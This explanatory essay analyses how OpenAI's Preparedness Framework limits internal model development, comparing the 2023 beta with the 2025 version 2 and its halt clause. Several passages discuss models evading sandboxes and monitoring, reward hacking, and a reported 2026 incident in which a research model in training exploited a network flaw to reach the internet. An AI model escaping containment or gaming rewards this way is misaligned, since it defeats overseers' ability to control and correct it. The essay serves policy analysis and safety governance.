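# Internal Development Limits in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

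## The Preparedness Framework and its terms

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published policy on how it measures dangerous capabilities in its AI models and what protections those capabilities require. It currently covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. In each area, OpenAI describes the capabilities that would make a model seriously dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises certain protections if a model has them. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

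The Preparedness Framework includes development limits, which are rules on whether OpenAI may continue building a model, even one it never plans to sell. The first version (December 2023, "the beta") allowed further development only of models that scored High risk or lower after safety measures. The April 2025 revision ("version 2") replaced that score with an instruction to halt development when a model reaches a level of ability labelled Critical, until OpenAI has specified protections strong enough for that level.

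### What can go wrong before release

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model without the filters and monitoring OpenAI put around it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) calls this exfiltration. It commits the company to hardening its security by the time any model scores High before safety measures are applied, whether or not the company plans to release that model.

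Employees are another possible source of harm, since some of them have access long before any customer does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company's approach to Critical models must hold up against malicious actors "either internal or external".

The model may also do something nobody asked for. OpenAI warns in version 2 that models able to get past its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and its monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a November 2026 Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, describes a mild case in which a research model still in training exploited a network configuration flaw on 20 September 2026 and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

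An AI system that can write training code and run experiments can also help build its successor without leaving the company. In the beta, OpenAI described the extreme case as an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at improving itself. OpenAI worried that the gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them".

A rule about release does not cover any of this. By August 2026, OpenAI had stated in general terms, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that building and testing models in-house gets riskier as their abilities increase.

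### The stages of a model's life

Developers build a large model in stages, and the framework's rules attach to different ones.

| Stage | What happens | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection | Development limit |
| Checkpoints | Engineers save copies of the partly trained model and can test them | Development limit |
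| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Training software rewards the model for success at tasks, often tasks that involve tools such as running code | Development limit |
| Evaluation | Staff test what the model can do and how well the protections hold | None of its own; the results show which other rules apply |
| Internal use | OpenAI's own staff or systems put the model to work | Internal-use rule, plus the development limit if training continues |
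| Release | Customers or the public get access | Release rule |

Training, testing and internal use can overlap. In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI planned to test models "before, during, and after training", and again whenever effective compute (processing power, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Staff may also use one checkpoint while reinforcement learning continues from another.

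A development limit depends on someone testing the model during development. In the beta, OpenAI said that its processes applied to training runs and that it would evaluate checkpoints periodically. In version 2, by contrast, OpenAI ties testing mainly to deployments and commits to selecting a checkpoint for testing during development only if its forecasts and threat models (detailed accounts of how a harm could occur) suggest that the model might pose a severe risk before external release.

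OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, groups the stages more coarsely than before, into research, where models train and run in sandboxes; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI now thinks it should train frontier models with no live internet access. In internal deployment, however, employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, IT之家 reported. This is a good reason to have an internal-use rule separate from the development limit, because a model can become more dangerous without further training if someone gives it more access.

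### "Development", "deployment" and what falls between them

The beta's two central rules depend on the terms "deployment" and "development", which OpenAI defined in a footnote. Deployment is "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", and development is "the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology".

Suppose OpenAI finishes training a model, keeps it in-house, and lets a few hundred engineers use it to fix bugs in the billing software. This is hardly a release for external impact, since nobody outside has access, and it is hardly development, since nobody is improving the model. If the same engineers use it to write training code for the next model, that could count as development, depending on whether "the technology" means that one model or OpenAI's models in general. The footnote doesn't specify which.

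OpenAI could continue developing a model that scored High after safety measures, but could not deploy it. It is unclear from the two rules and their footnote whether staff could use such a model every day. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpreted the deployment commitments as "unfortunately" covering only external deployment. It contrasted them with the policy of Anthropic, a rival developer, which counts internal use as deployment.

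That is probably the right reading of the footnote, though OpenAI did not stick to its own definition. The beta's security section listed measures that a High model "might require". One was "deploying only into restricted environments", by which OpenAI meant making the model available to run only there. Another was restricting access to a limited set of named people. So the beta did consider limits on staff access at High, but they were meant to prevent theft and did little about what a model might do on its own once an employee had given it a task.

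In version 2 OpenAI uses "deployment" for both internal and external use, often with an adjective to show which it means. The High row for biological and chemical capability requires safeguards against misuse "before external deployment", while the one for cybersecurity adds a requirement for "large-scale internal deployment". Testing also covers "significant agents deployed only internally", where an agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. But the general statement on High models omits the adjective and requires safeguards "before they are deployed". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another forum commentary, calls the new text a clear improvement because it "prominently includes risks from misalignment during internal deployment", but still says version 2 "isn't much of a commitment".

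Internal use means use of a model by OpenAI's own staff or systems, whether or not the public can use it too. OpenAI calls this internal deployment.

### Evaluations, thresholds, safeguards, misalignment

A capability evaluation tests how capable a model is of doing something dangerous. The aim is to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of it. Under version 2, OpenAI runs these tests with the strongest system settings, with the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps it on task), and on a variant that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Some tests are automated and have a preset score that signals a possible problem. Others, which OpenAI calls deep dives, are slower and draw on human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better techniques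 may bring out more later. A model can therefore exceed a development limit before any test shows it.

A threshold is a written description of an ability that triggers a required response. The beta framework had four risk levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and OpenAI scored each model before safety measures (pre-mitigation) and after them (post-mitigation). Version 2 has only High and Critical, which describe what the model can do regardless of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way for a model to be Critical is to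 find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

A safeguard is a measure that reduces the risk from a capable model, such as refusing dangerous requests, monitoring, restricting access, or sandboxing. OpenAI called these measures mitigations in the beta. In version 2, it has a separate list of security controls, which protect the model from theft. It divides the remaining safeguards into those against malicious users who exploit the model and those against a misaligned model that causes harm by itself.

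Misalignment means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, whether or not anything like malice is involved. One common form is reward hacking, which OpenAI describes as finding ways to earn high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. This can be a nuisance in a chatbot, but it could become a break-in if the model has hacking skills and a connection to the company's network. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests from outsiders might not prevent that.

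### How much harm counts

In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI used the term "catastrophic risk" for any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals", including existential risk. Version 2 replaced this term with "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

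The dollar figure stayed the same, but the human toll changed from "many" to "thousands", which is more precise and probably stricter. An accident that killed 300 people could have fitted the beta's wording but does not fit version 2's. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

This definition helps determine which capabilities get thresholds, and therefore which ones can stop development. To become a Tracked Category (version 2's name for an area with thresholds and required responses), a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe in the sense just given, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Persuasion was one of the beta's four categories, alongside cybersecurity,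 model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI dropped it from version 2 because it did not meet these criteria. The thresholds concern what a model is able to do, so a limit can apply even if no harm has occurred.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, gives a third definition. Its threshold is far lower: a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The 300-death accident would meet it. But the document applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

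### The documents and their dates

- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the beta.
- **15 April 2025:** OpenAI publishes version 2.
- **28 May 2026:** OpenAI publishes the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.
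- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI announces that it will rewrite the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment".

The August announcement followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI concluded from the incident that sandboxes alone cannot contain its strongest models. The announcement also followed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The idea of a Critical level dates from 2023, but the halt instruction now attached to it dates from 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dates most of the existing document to 2023.

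OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which designated Astra the company's first Critical model on 1 September, linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework it was applying. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The paper added that OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but did not make clear whether this would be the new Preparedness Framework or something separate. The November post on managing risk describes new procedures at every stage of a model's life, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026, so Version 2 still governs when the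 company has to stop.

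## The 2023 rule: development only at High risk or below

The beta framework allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if the model scored High or lower with safety measures in place. The meaning of that score is less clear for a model still inside the company, where some staff can run a version without safety measures.

### Scoring a model twice

OpenAI planned to give each model two scores. The pre-mitigation score was for the model at its most dangerous, which OpenAI called the "worst known case". Staff would test base models, which have not yet learned to act as assistants, with prompts written to bring out their full capabilities. They would also test versions fine-tuned (trained a little further) for a particular kind of misuse. None of these versions would have mitigations. OpenAI would repeat the tests throughout training, including whenever effective compute doubled or there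 was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

In practice, OpenAI deliberately trained models to answer dangerous questions. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a model that handles text, images and speech, describes a research-only version trained to answer biologically risky questions without refusing. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or the research-only version. According to the *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI also trained a pre-mitigation version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, to be helpful "even if the request would lead to unsafe answers" and kept it out of products.

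To turn test results into a risk level, OpenAI used indicators, its term for test scores it had matched to possible risk levels. When a result reached or came close to an indicator, the SAG examined the evidence in more depth and decided the level.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated a model Medium if it made an attacker much more productive at key tasks, for instance by halving the time they took. A High model could produce proofs of concept for valuable attacks on well-defended targets with no human help, or carry out a whole operation if given a detailed strategy. A Critical model could build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that defenders do not yet know about) "across all software projects", or invent and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. In biology, a model could be rated High for enabling someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate course to create a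 known threat, and it was Critical if it enabled anyone to do so. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

The beta's other two categories were persuasion and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, spread and do AI research without human help. A model's overall score was its highest score in any category, as OpenAI explained for GPT-4o, so three Low scores could not offset a Critical one.

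Staff would then add mitigations and run the same tests on the protected version, again looking for the worst case they knew how to produce. This gave the post-mitigation score, which OpenAI described as a way of tracking the "net output" of developing capability and safety together. The company kept the pre-mitigation score for other purposes, mainly to decide how much security the model needed and how much mitigation work remained.

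### What each score permitted

OpenAI attached three "safety baselines" to the scores. One covered theft of the model, one covered release and one covered further development.

| Score | Consequence |
|---|---|
| High or Critical before mitigation | OpenAI hardens its security against theft by the time the model gets there |
| Low or Medium after mitigation | OpenAI may release the model and develop it further |
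| High after mitigation | OpenAI may develop the model further but not release it |
| Critical after mitigation | OpenAI may do neither, apart from work that makes the model safer |

OpenAI could develop models that scored High or below, but it could release only those that scored below High. People often confuse the two rules and say that development also required a score below High. Launch coverage got the development rule right. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company would stop development if it couldn't reduce the risk below Critical. OpenAI may have added to the confusion in August 2024, when it mentioned only the release rule in the GPT-4o card. By early 2025, it was printing both rules together in its summary of the o3-mini card, and it did the same for the models that followed.

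The first of two worked examples at the end of the beta also shows that development could continue at High risk. In it, a newly trained model scores High in persuasion before mitigation. OpenAI holds back the release and tightens security against foreign disinformation groups, which are most likely to want the model. It continues development with regular tests while it looks for mitigations that will bring the score down to Medium.

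Under this rule, a model could score Critical before mitigation and still qualify for further training, as long as the mitigations brought it down to High. The beta therefore did not limit capability itself, whereas Version 2 does, at least in its wording.

The development limit may be higher than the deployment limit partly because a model inside the company reaches far fewer people than a released one. Engineers also need to keep working on a High model to reduce its risk to Medium. OpenAI exempted safety work from the development limit, but much ordinary engineering would not clearly fall under that exemption.

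### The development passage, clause by clause

OpenAI set out the limit in a short passage headed "Restricting development". It opens with the one-line rule, then goes further in a sentence beginning "In other words". If a model reaches Critical before mitigation in any category, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company commits to having enough mitigations to bring the overall score back to High at most. These must be ready by the time the model reaches Critical in development, "let alone deployment".

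A prediction is therefore enough to trigger the rule, and the mitigations must be in place before a model has the capability. This is an important strength, because a company that waited for a test to show Critical risk would already have the dangerous model on its servers.

The rule is only as reliable as the forecast. OpenAI promised research on how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, and a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board. But it set no margin of error, such as a rule that a model close to Critical counts as Critical. One early reader of the beta regretted this, and pointed out that Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at capability levels slightly below those it was worried about.

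The passage then says that the limit "should not preclude safety-enhancing development". Some exception is necessary, since otherwise OpenAI could not train a Critical model to refuse dangerous requests or study why it misbehaves. But OpenAI didn't define "safety-enhancing", and many kinds of training improve both safety and capability. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it easier to control but also more useful to an attacker. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* warned that one must always watch for overlap between safety work and capability work.

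Outside the exception, OpenAI said it would focus its efforts as a company on the safety problems and continue capability work only "if we can reasonably assure ourselves" that doing so is safe. It is unclear how this condition relates to the scores. It might be an extra requirement, so that even a model brought down to High needs a separate finding that further training is safe. Or it might just describe the purpose of the scoring process, in which case it adds nothing. Either way, the judgment is made within OpenAI, where leadership decides on the SAG's advice and the board can overrule the decision.

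In the last sentence, OpenAI said that to protect against Critical pre-mitigation risk, it needs "dependable evidence" that the model is aligned enough not to start Critical-level tasks "unless explicitly instructed to do so". This is the only place in the three baselines where OpenAI addresses a model that does harm without being asked. OpenAI did not specify a test or a standard of evidence. The requirement is also fairly modest, because a model that launches a devastating cyberattack whenever someone tells it to would meet it. Other mitigations would have to guard against people who give such instructions.

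### A forecast of Critical risk in cybersecurity

The beta's second worked example is a forecast, and it is the most detailed account OpenAI gave of how the development limit would operate.

The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, discovers a much more effective way of prompting models. It updates its scaling estimates and projects that the cybersecurity score will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. The team includes the forecast in its report and asks the SAG to fast-track it. The SAG and the CEO accept the evidence.

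If a model's post-mitigation score would exceed High, OpenAI stops training and developing the model until it has mitigations that will keep the score at High or below. It also secures the model against anyone who would now have a reason to steal it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consults other teams and draws up a list of mitigations, the CEO approves the list, and the board lets the decision stand.

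The Preparedness team keeps testing the worst-case and mitigated versions of the model every month. OpenAI may do the further development that takes the model to Critical only after the team concludes that the mitigations are sufficient and outside auditors confirm this, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

So in the example, OpenAI halts a model's training partway through, based on a projection alone. Few companies had publicly committed to anything like that in 2023. OpenAI also chose a realistic cause for the alarm. Staff had learned to get more out of the model without making it stronger, which means their earlier test scores were too low.

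OpenAI never says what the mitigations in the example are, though the quality of the plan depends entirely on them. Another problem is that the testers and auditors approve the mitigations before the model becomes Critical, so they check them on a weaker model than the one the mitigations will have to restrain. A sandbox that holds a High model might not hold a Critical one, because a better hacker is also better at escaping sandboxes. The monthly tests would presumably continue after training resumed, but by then the Critical model would exist.

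### What lowers the risk of an unreleased model?

OpenAI listed several mitigations that might lower a score: refusals, redacting training data, restricting deployment to trusted users, compartmentalization (splitting up who has access to what) and alerting distribution partners. Some of these reduce risk much more for a released model than for one under development.

Refusals are the clearest case, and OpenAI has tested their effect. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers OpenAI's product for multi-step web research, reports results on long-form questions about creating a biological threat. The unmitigated model, without web access, scored above 20% on every stage, while the released version refused and scored 0% on all the steps of physically producing a threat. With web access, the unmitigated model scored 62% on a set of 350 troubleshooting questions about virology experiments,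 and the released one scored 55%. Safety training had taught the model to refuse openly dangerous requests but left most of its laboratory knowledge intact.

The refusals matter for a customer who can reach only the released version. But OpenAI had both versions, and some employees could run the one that never refuses because testing required it. Anyone who stole that version would have it too. During training, a model may not have learned to refuse anything yet.

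Redacting training data works better here, because a model that never learned how to produce a pathogen can't explain it to employees or customers. But OpenAI reported in the GPT-4o card that most of its effective testing and mitigation came after pre-training, because filtering alone could not deal with "nuanced and context-specific harms".

OpenAI uses "containment" to mean measures against the risks of merely possessing a powerful model. Besides a short list of named users and restricted environments, OpenAI thought a model scoring High before mitigation might need a strict approval process for access, limits on who could see its weights and the algorithmic secrets behind it, technical controls on what the model could do, and a higher priority for information security.

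These measures reduce the risk from a model that staff can run without refusals. A model that five approved researchers can use in an isolated environment is much less dangerous than the same model on every engineer's laptop.

The tests don't measure containment. OpenAI said it would run the same evaluations before and after mitigation, on different versions of the model. Those evaluations can detect refusals but not access restrictions, because a model solves just as many hacking challenges whether five people have access to it or five hundred. OpenAI evidently thought access should count, since it noted in brackets that restricting deployment to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation, but it gave no method for turning access rules into a score. If a model in the middle of training went from Critical to High because of containment, the change would rest on the SAG's judgement rather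 than a measurement.

Below Critical, the beta did little to restrict use inside the company. A High model was within the development limit, and the release limit probably did not cover OpenAI's own staff. Evidence of alignment was required only at Critical. The remaining safeguard was the security baseline, which protected against theft. Suppose a model could carry out a complete cyberattack on a hardened target when given a plan. OpenAI's engineers could have used that model for everyday work, with access to the company's own systems, and no rule would have required monitoring of its actions there.

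### Objections to the rule and the case for it

Zvi was glad the framework existed and said it exceeded his expectations. He liked having one threshold for release and another for further training. He also preferred OpenAI's promise to test at every doubling of compute to Anthropic's promise to test at every fourfold increase. His main complaint was that the Critical thresholds were too high.

In cybersecurity, the first route to Critical required working exploits across all software projects. A model that could break into half of the world's software would fall short. If it also needed a person to plan its attacks on hardened targets, OpenAI would rate it High and could keep training it. Zvi wanted to replace "all" with "a majority of" or even "a substantial percentage of". He thought a model meeting the definition as written could potentially get control over civilization, and was "not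 comfortable with training such a system, or letting it hang out internally".

He also thought High and Critical were too close together. He guessed that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of an introductory science course in six months with a textbook and GPT-4's help, so a model that could help a student who had taken such a course could help almost anyone. If the two levels are close, a model could go from High to Critical, and so cross the development limit, between two rounds of testing, leaving OpenAI little time to prepare mitigations.

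Others reached the same view of the thresholds. The early reader who regretted the missing margin had at first called the launch a good day for AI safety, but withdrew most of that praise a day later, reasoning that a system might plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category.

Zvi objected most to the development passage. "You do not get to count your mitigations anymore," he wrote, "unless those mitigations are continuous." He argued that nobody knows whether the training process is safe once a model can hack any computer or copy itself out of the company, so OpenAI should stop while there is still only a risk of reaching Critical. If it reached Critical by accident, he thought it should halt and consider deleting the model and alerting the authorities. He considered the decision to continue the most important one in the framework, and he didn't want to rely on OpenAI's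 assurances to itself because "it is easy to fool oneself in the moment".

OpenAI had already done part of what Zvi wanted by making forecasts a trigger, but they disagreed about what should happen next. OpenAI would have added mitigations and then trained the model up to Critical, whereas Zvi would have kept it below that level.

OpenAI has a decent argument for counting mitigations. A rule that ignored them would treat a model in an isolated room and a model on the open internet as equally risky, which is plainly wrong. It would also give the company less reason to build protections for unreleased models. Aleksander Madry, who headed the Preparedness team, made a broader case at the launch, telling Axios that "we really need to have science". He hoped that other companies would do something similar and that the approach could be a model for regulation. Because the levels and consequences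 were published in advance, outsiders could at least check a decision against the rule. Madry's team then had four people, a small group for continual testing in four fields, though he expected to have 15 to 20.

Whether mitigations should count depends a lot on the kind of danger. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen does nothing until somebody asks it, so controlling who can ask is a real protection, even during training. Zvi partly conceded this, saying he could imagine a system at Critical in biology that was safe as long as nobody provoked it. He found that much harder to imagine for hacking and autonomy, where the model itself might attack. He seems to be right, since the research model that got onto the internet during training in September 2026 was a mild case of what he feared.

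Zvi's objection about good faith is harder to answer. He worried that OpenAI might tune its mitigations until a model just passed the tests, scoring something like 2.9 on a scale where 3 is High. His example came from the beta's invented scorecard, where mitigations reduce a model's power to persuade people about politics. He pointed out that if the mitigation is simply to refuse political requests, the model can still persuade people of many other things. The lower score would then overstate how much the danger had fallen.

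### How close any model came

The published scores for four releases between August 2024 and early 2025 are all at least two levels below the development limit. The *GPT-4.5 system card* covers the last of the four, which was then OpenAI's largest model.

| Model | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Low | Low | Medium (borderline) | Low |
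| o3-mini | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium risk only because its written arguments narrowly crossed the persuasion threshold. Its political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but OpenAI found that they did better in three of twelve cases. GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts at tasks such as copying itself to new machines and acquiring resources.

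OpenAI's models improved quickly after that, particularly at hacking. The company tested them with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o solved 1% of the professional-level challenges, given 10 attempts at each. Six months later, deep research solved 47% without web access, given 12 attempts. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its set of challenges between the two tests. With web access, deep research solved 70%, but much of the gain came from finding published solutions. None of these results reached the High threshold. OpenAI also cautioned that such challenges are a poor imitation of real attacks, because a contestant gets a single well-defined task and knows that a flaw exists.

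Biology was the closest case. OpenAI wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which was the threshold for High risk, and that it expected them to cross it soon. The warning concerned release and theft, since development could have continued at High.

The scores also give some idea of how strictly the SAG applied the two-score system. It rated o3-mini's post-mitigation risk the same as its pre-mitigation risk, which OpenAI said was "to err on the side of caution". Deep research also remained at Medium in biology after mitigation, despite its refusals. So the SAG gave refusals little or no credit, as a sceptic like Zvi would have wanted. But this caution didn't restrict OpenAI, because a model at Medium could be sold and trained further whether or not its refusals counted. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether the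 SAG would have been as strict if continuing a large training run had depended on crediting the mitigations.

OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 seven weeks after it published the deep research card. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI next launched o3 and o4-mini, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the SAG found neither model reached the new High threshold in any category.

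## The 2025 rule: halt development at Critical capability

In version 2, OpenAI measures what a model can do and then judges separately whether its safeguards are good enough, instead of combining the two in one score as before. A model that reaches Critical is still rated Critical however good its safeguards are. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not written such a standard when it published this rule in April 2025.

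### Measuring capability without the safeguards

In the version 2 change log, OpenAI calls the beta's practice of rerunning the capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach".

OpenAI doesn't spell out the flaw there, which is that the tests mostly ask for dangerous help directly, and a model trained to refuse will refuse. An attacker who gets a refusal tries again, rewording the request or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. A low score on the protected model shows that it turns down plain requests, but is weak evidence of how long its refusals would hold against a determined attacker.

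OpenAI now determines the capability level by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, so training a model to refuse can't move it from Critical to High. It assesses safeguards separately. For each plausible way the model could cause severe harm, staff choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and the score it must reach.

If a model might break out of its sandbox during training and attack outside computers, OpenAI can have testers attack the sandbox. It also suggests "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to get past simpler, weaker versions of the real controls. If the model succeeds, OpenAI has some warning that the real controls may soon fail. The beta's scores could not reflect such a result.

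Staff put the evidence in a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and any known limitations. The SAG then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what that phrase means in practice, but it mostly added rules about what staff must write down and who reviews it. It did not attach a number or a required level of confidence to the phrase.

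This is still a better way to think about the problem than the beta's. It also deals with part of Zvi's worry that OpenAI would tune its mitigations until a model scored just below the threshold, because mitigations no longer lower a score. But the same people now make a looser judgement about whether the mitigations are sufficient, and they could fool themselves about that too.

### The passages that make up the limit

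The beta had a short passage headed "Restricting development". Version 2 has no equivalent passage, so readers have to piece together the limit on development from several places.

The halt clause is in the table of the three Tracked Categories. In each category's row for Critical capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The cybersecurity row uses slightly different wording, "security controls standards". The document uses the word "halt" only in these three rows. The clause is worded as an order, but its column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines".

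Section 4.2, on whether safeguards are sufficient, instead requires systems that reach Critical capability to have "safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". The introduction to version 2 repeats this requirement and adds that it holds "irrespective of deployment plans".

Section 4.4, which is three short paragraphs long, is the only part of version 2 devoted to internal development limits. It covers models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach Critical capability", which OpenAI says present severe dangers. These models need additional safety and security controls during development, even if OpenAI never releases them. The controls must work against both malicious people and misalignment in the model itself. The SAG can also order a deep dive when automated tests suggest that a model is close to Critical.

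The heading of section 4.4 refers to increasing safeguards "before internal use and further development", but the section has no separate rule for internal use. Section 4.4 is also the only one of these passages in which a forecast is enough to trigger a requirement, and that requirement is for more safeguards. The halt clause does not mention forecasts.

### When the halt ends

Read literally, the clause ends the halt once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that "would" meet the standard, even if nobody has built or tested them. OpenAI could find that a model is Critical, approve a document describing the right sandboxes, monitoring and access rules, and resume training within two weeks with none of them in place.

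Section 4.2 would forbid that, since it requires safeguards that work. The most sensible reading is that both conditions apply. OpenAI halts development until it has a standard, and after that it may train the model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. Nothing in version 2 contradicts this reading.

The two conditions are not equally firm, because the instruction to stop is explicit only when the standard is missing. If the standard exists but the safeguards are late or fail, the reader has to infer a stop from the word "require".

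The SAG's procedure doesn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI wrote it for releases. The SAG assesses the safeguards for a "proposed deployment" and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stronger ones or different deployment conditions. The SAG could presumably adapt the procedure, but OpenAI hasn't described what evidence would justify the next stage of training for a Critical model that nobody plans to deploy.

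OpenAI can also avoid the halt altogether, for the first model to reach Critical capability and any later one, by specifying a Critical standard beforehand. The clause is a backstop in case OpenAI has no such standard ready. Once the standard exists, version 2 doesn't cap capability any more than the beta did.

It is also unclear what has to halt. In the beta's worked example, OpenAI stopped the training and development of "that model". Version 2 refers only to "further development", and OpenAI dropped the footnote that defined "development". If a checkpoint turns out to be Critical, the natural reading is that work on that model stops. Work on a successor could perhaps continue, even though the successor would probably be stronger. Section 4.4 would then require extra safeguards for the successor if someone forecast that it would reach Critical.

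When OpenAI summarizes its rule, it tends to use the language of section 4.2. Its April 2025 announcement repeats the requirement for safeguards during development and doesn't mention a halt. Its September 2026 announcement about Astra says that the model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", and again leaves out the halt clause. The Frontier Governance Framework also allows continued development and internal use when the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. This suggests that OpenAI sees Critical as a level at which it must protect a model well enough to continue training it, and that it would halt development only when it can't.

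### One model under both versions

Suppose OpenAI is training a model that it never intends to release. The model is already High in cybersecurity, and staff forecast that it will reach Critical in four months, before the training run ends.

| | The beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The forecast. Once the SAG and the CEO accept it, training stops unless sufficient mitigations are ready | The forecast brings extra safeguards. The halt applies only if the model reaches Critical and OpenAI has no Critical standard |
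| **Timing of tests** | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before a deployment. During training, OpenAI tests a checkpoint if its forecasts and threat models justify it |
| **Effect of safeguards** | They can bring the score down from Critical to High | They can't change the capability level. The SAG judges whether they sufficiently minimize the risk |
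| **Exemption for safety work** | Yes, for "safety-enhancing development", which OpenAI doesn't define | None |
| **Condition for resuming** | Mitigations keep the score at High or below, and outside auditors confirm this if OpenAI can find qualified ones | OpenAI specifies a Critical standard. Under section 4.2, safeguards must also sufficiently minimize the risk |

Under the beta framework, training stops in the first month, while the model is still at High capability. OpenAI develops and tests mitigations, then lets the model reach Critical with them in place.

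Under version 2, training continues, but Section 4.4 requires more safeguards. OpenAI also promises to "start to work on safeguards" when a system looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. This is weaker than the beta's promise to have mitigations ready by the time the model reached the threshold.

Whether training ever stops then depends on a test. OpenAI's examples of what it must test are all deployments, and this model has not been deployed. Only the sentence about checkpoints covers it, and there OpenAI selects "an appropriate checkpoint", in the singular. A forecast of Critical cyber capability should be more than enough reason to select one. But if the model reaches Critical in month three and staff test it in month four, it will have trained for a month as a Critical model with whatever safeguards OpenAI had added by then. If OpenAI wrote a standard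 in month two, the halt clause doesn't apply.

Version 2 better specifies the threats its safeguards must address. The beta required only dependable evidence that the model wouldn't start Critical-level tasks without instructions. Section 4.4 of version 2 requires an approach that holds up against a misaligned model and malicious insiders, and it applies from the forecast onwards. The main dangers with a hacking model in training are the model itself and the people with access to it.

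The missing exemption makes version 2 look very strict. Read literally, the halt would stop OpenAI from training the model to stay within its instructions and from using further training to find out which safeguards work. OpenAI probably didn't intend this. It would probably let safety training continue, and it would decide for itself what counts as safety training, as it would have under the beta.

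### What OpenAI removed

Version 2 drops the beta's compute-based testing schedule, under which a run that used eight times the effective compute of the last tested model would have been due for testing about three times. Under version 2, such a run might be due for testing once, or not until someone proposes to deploy the resulting model.

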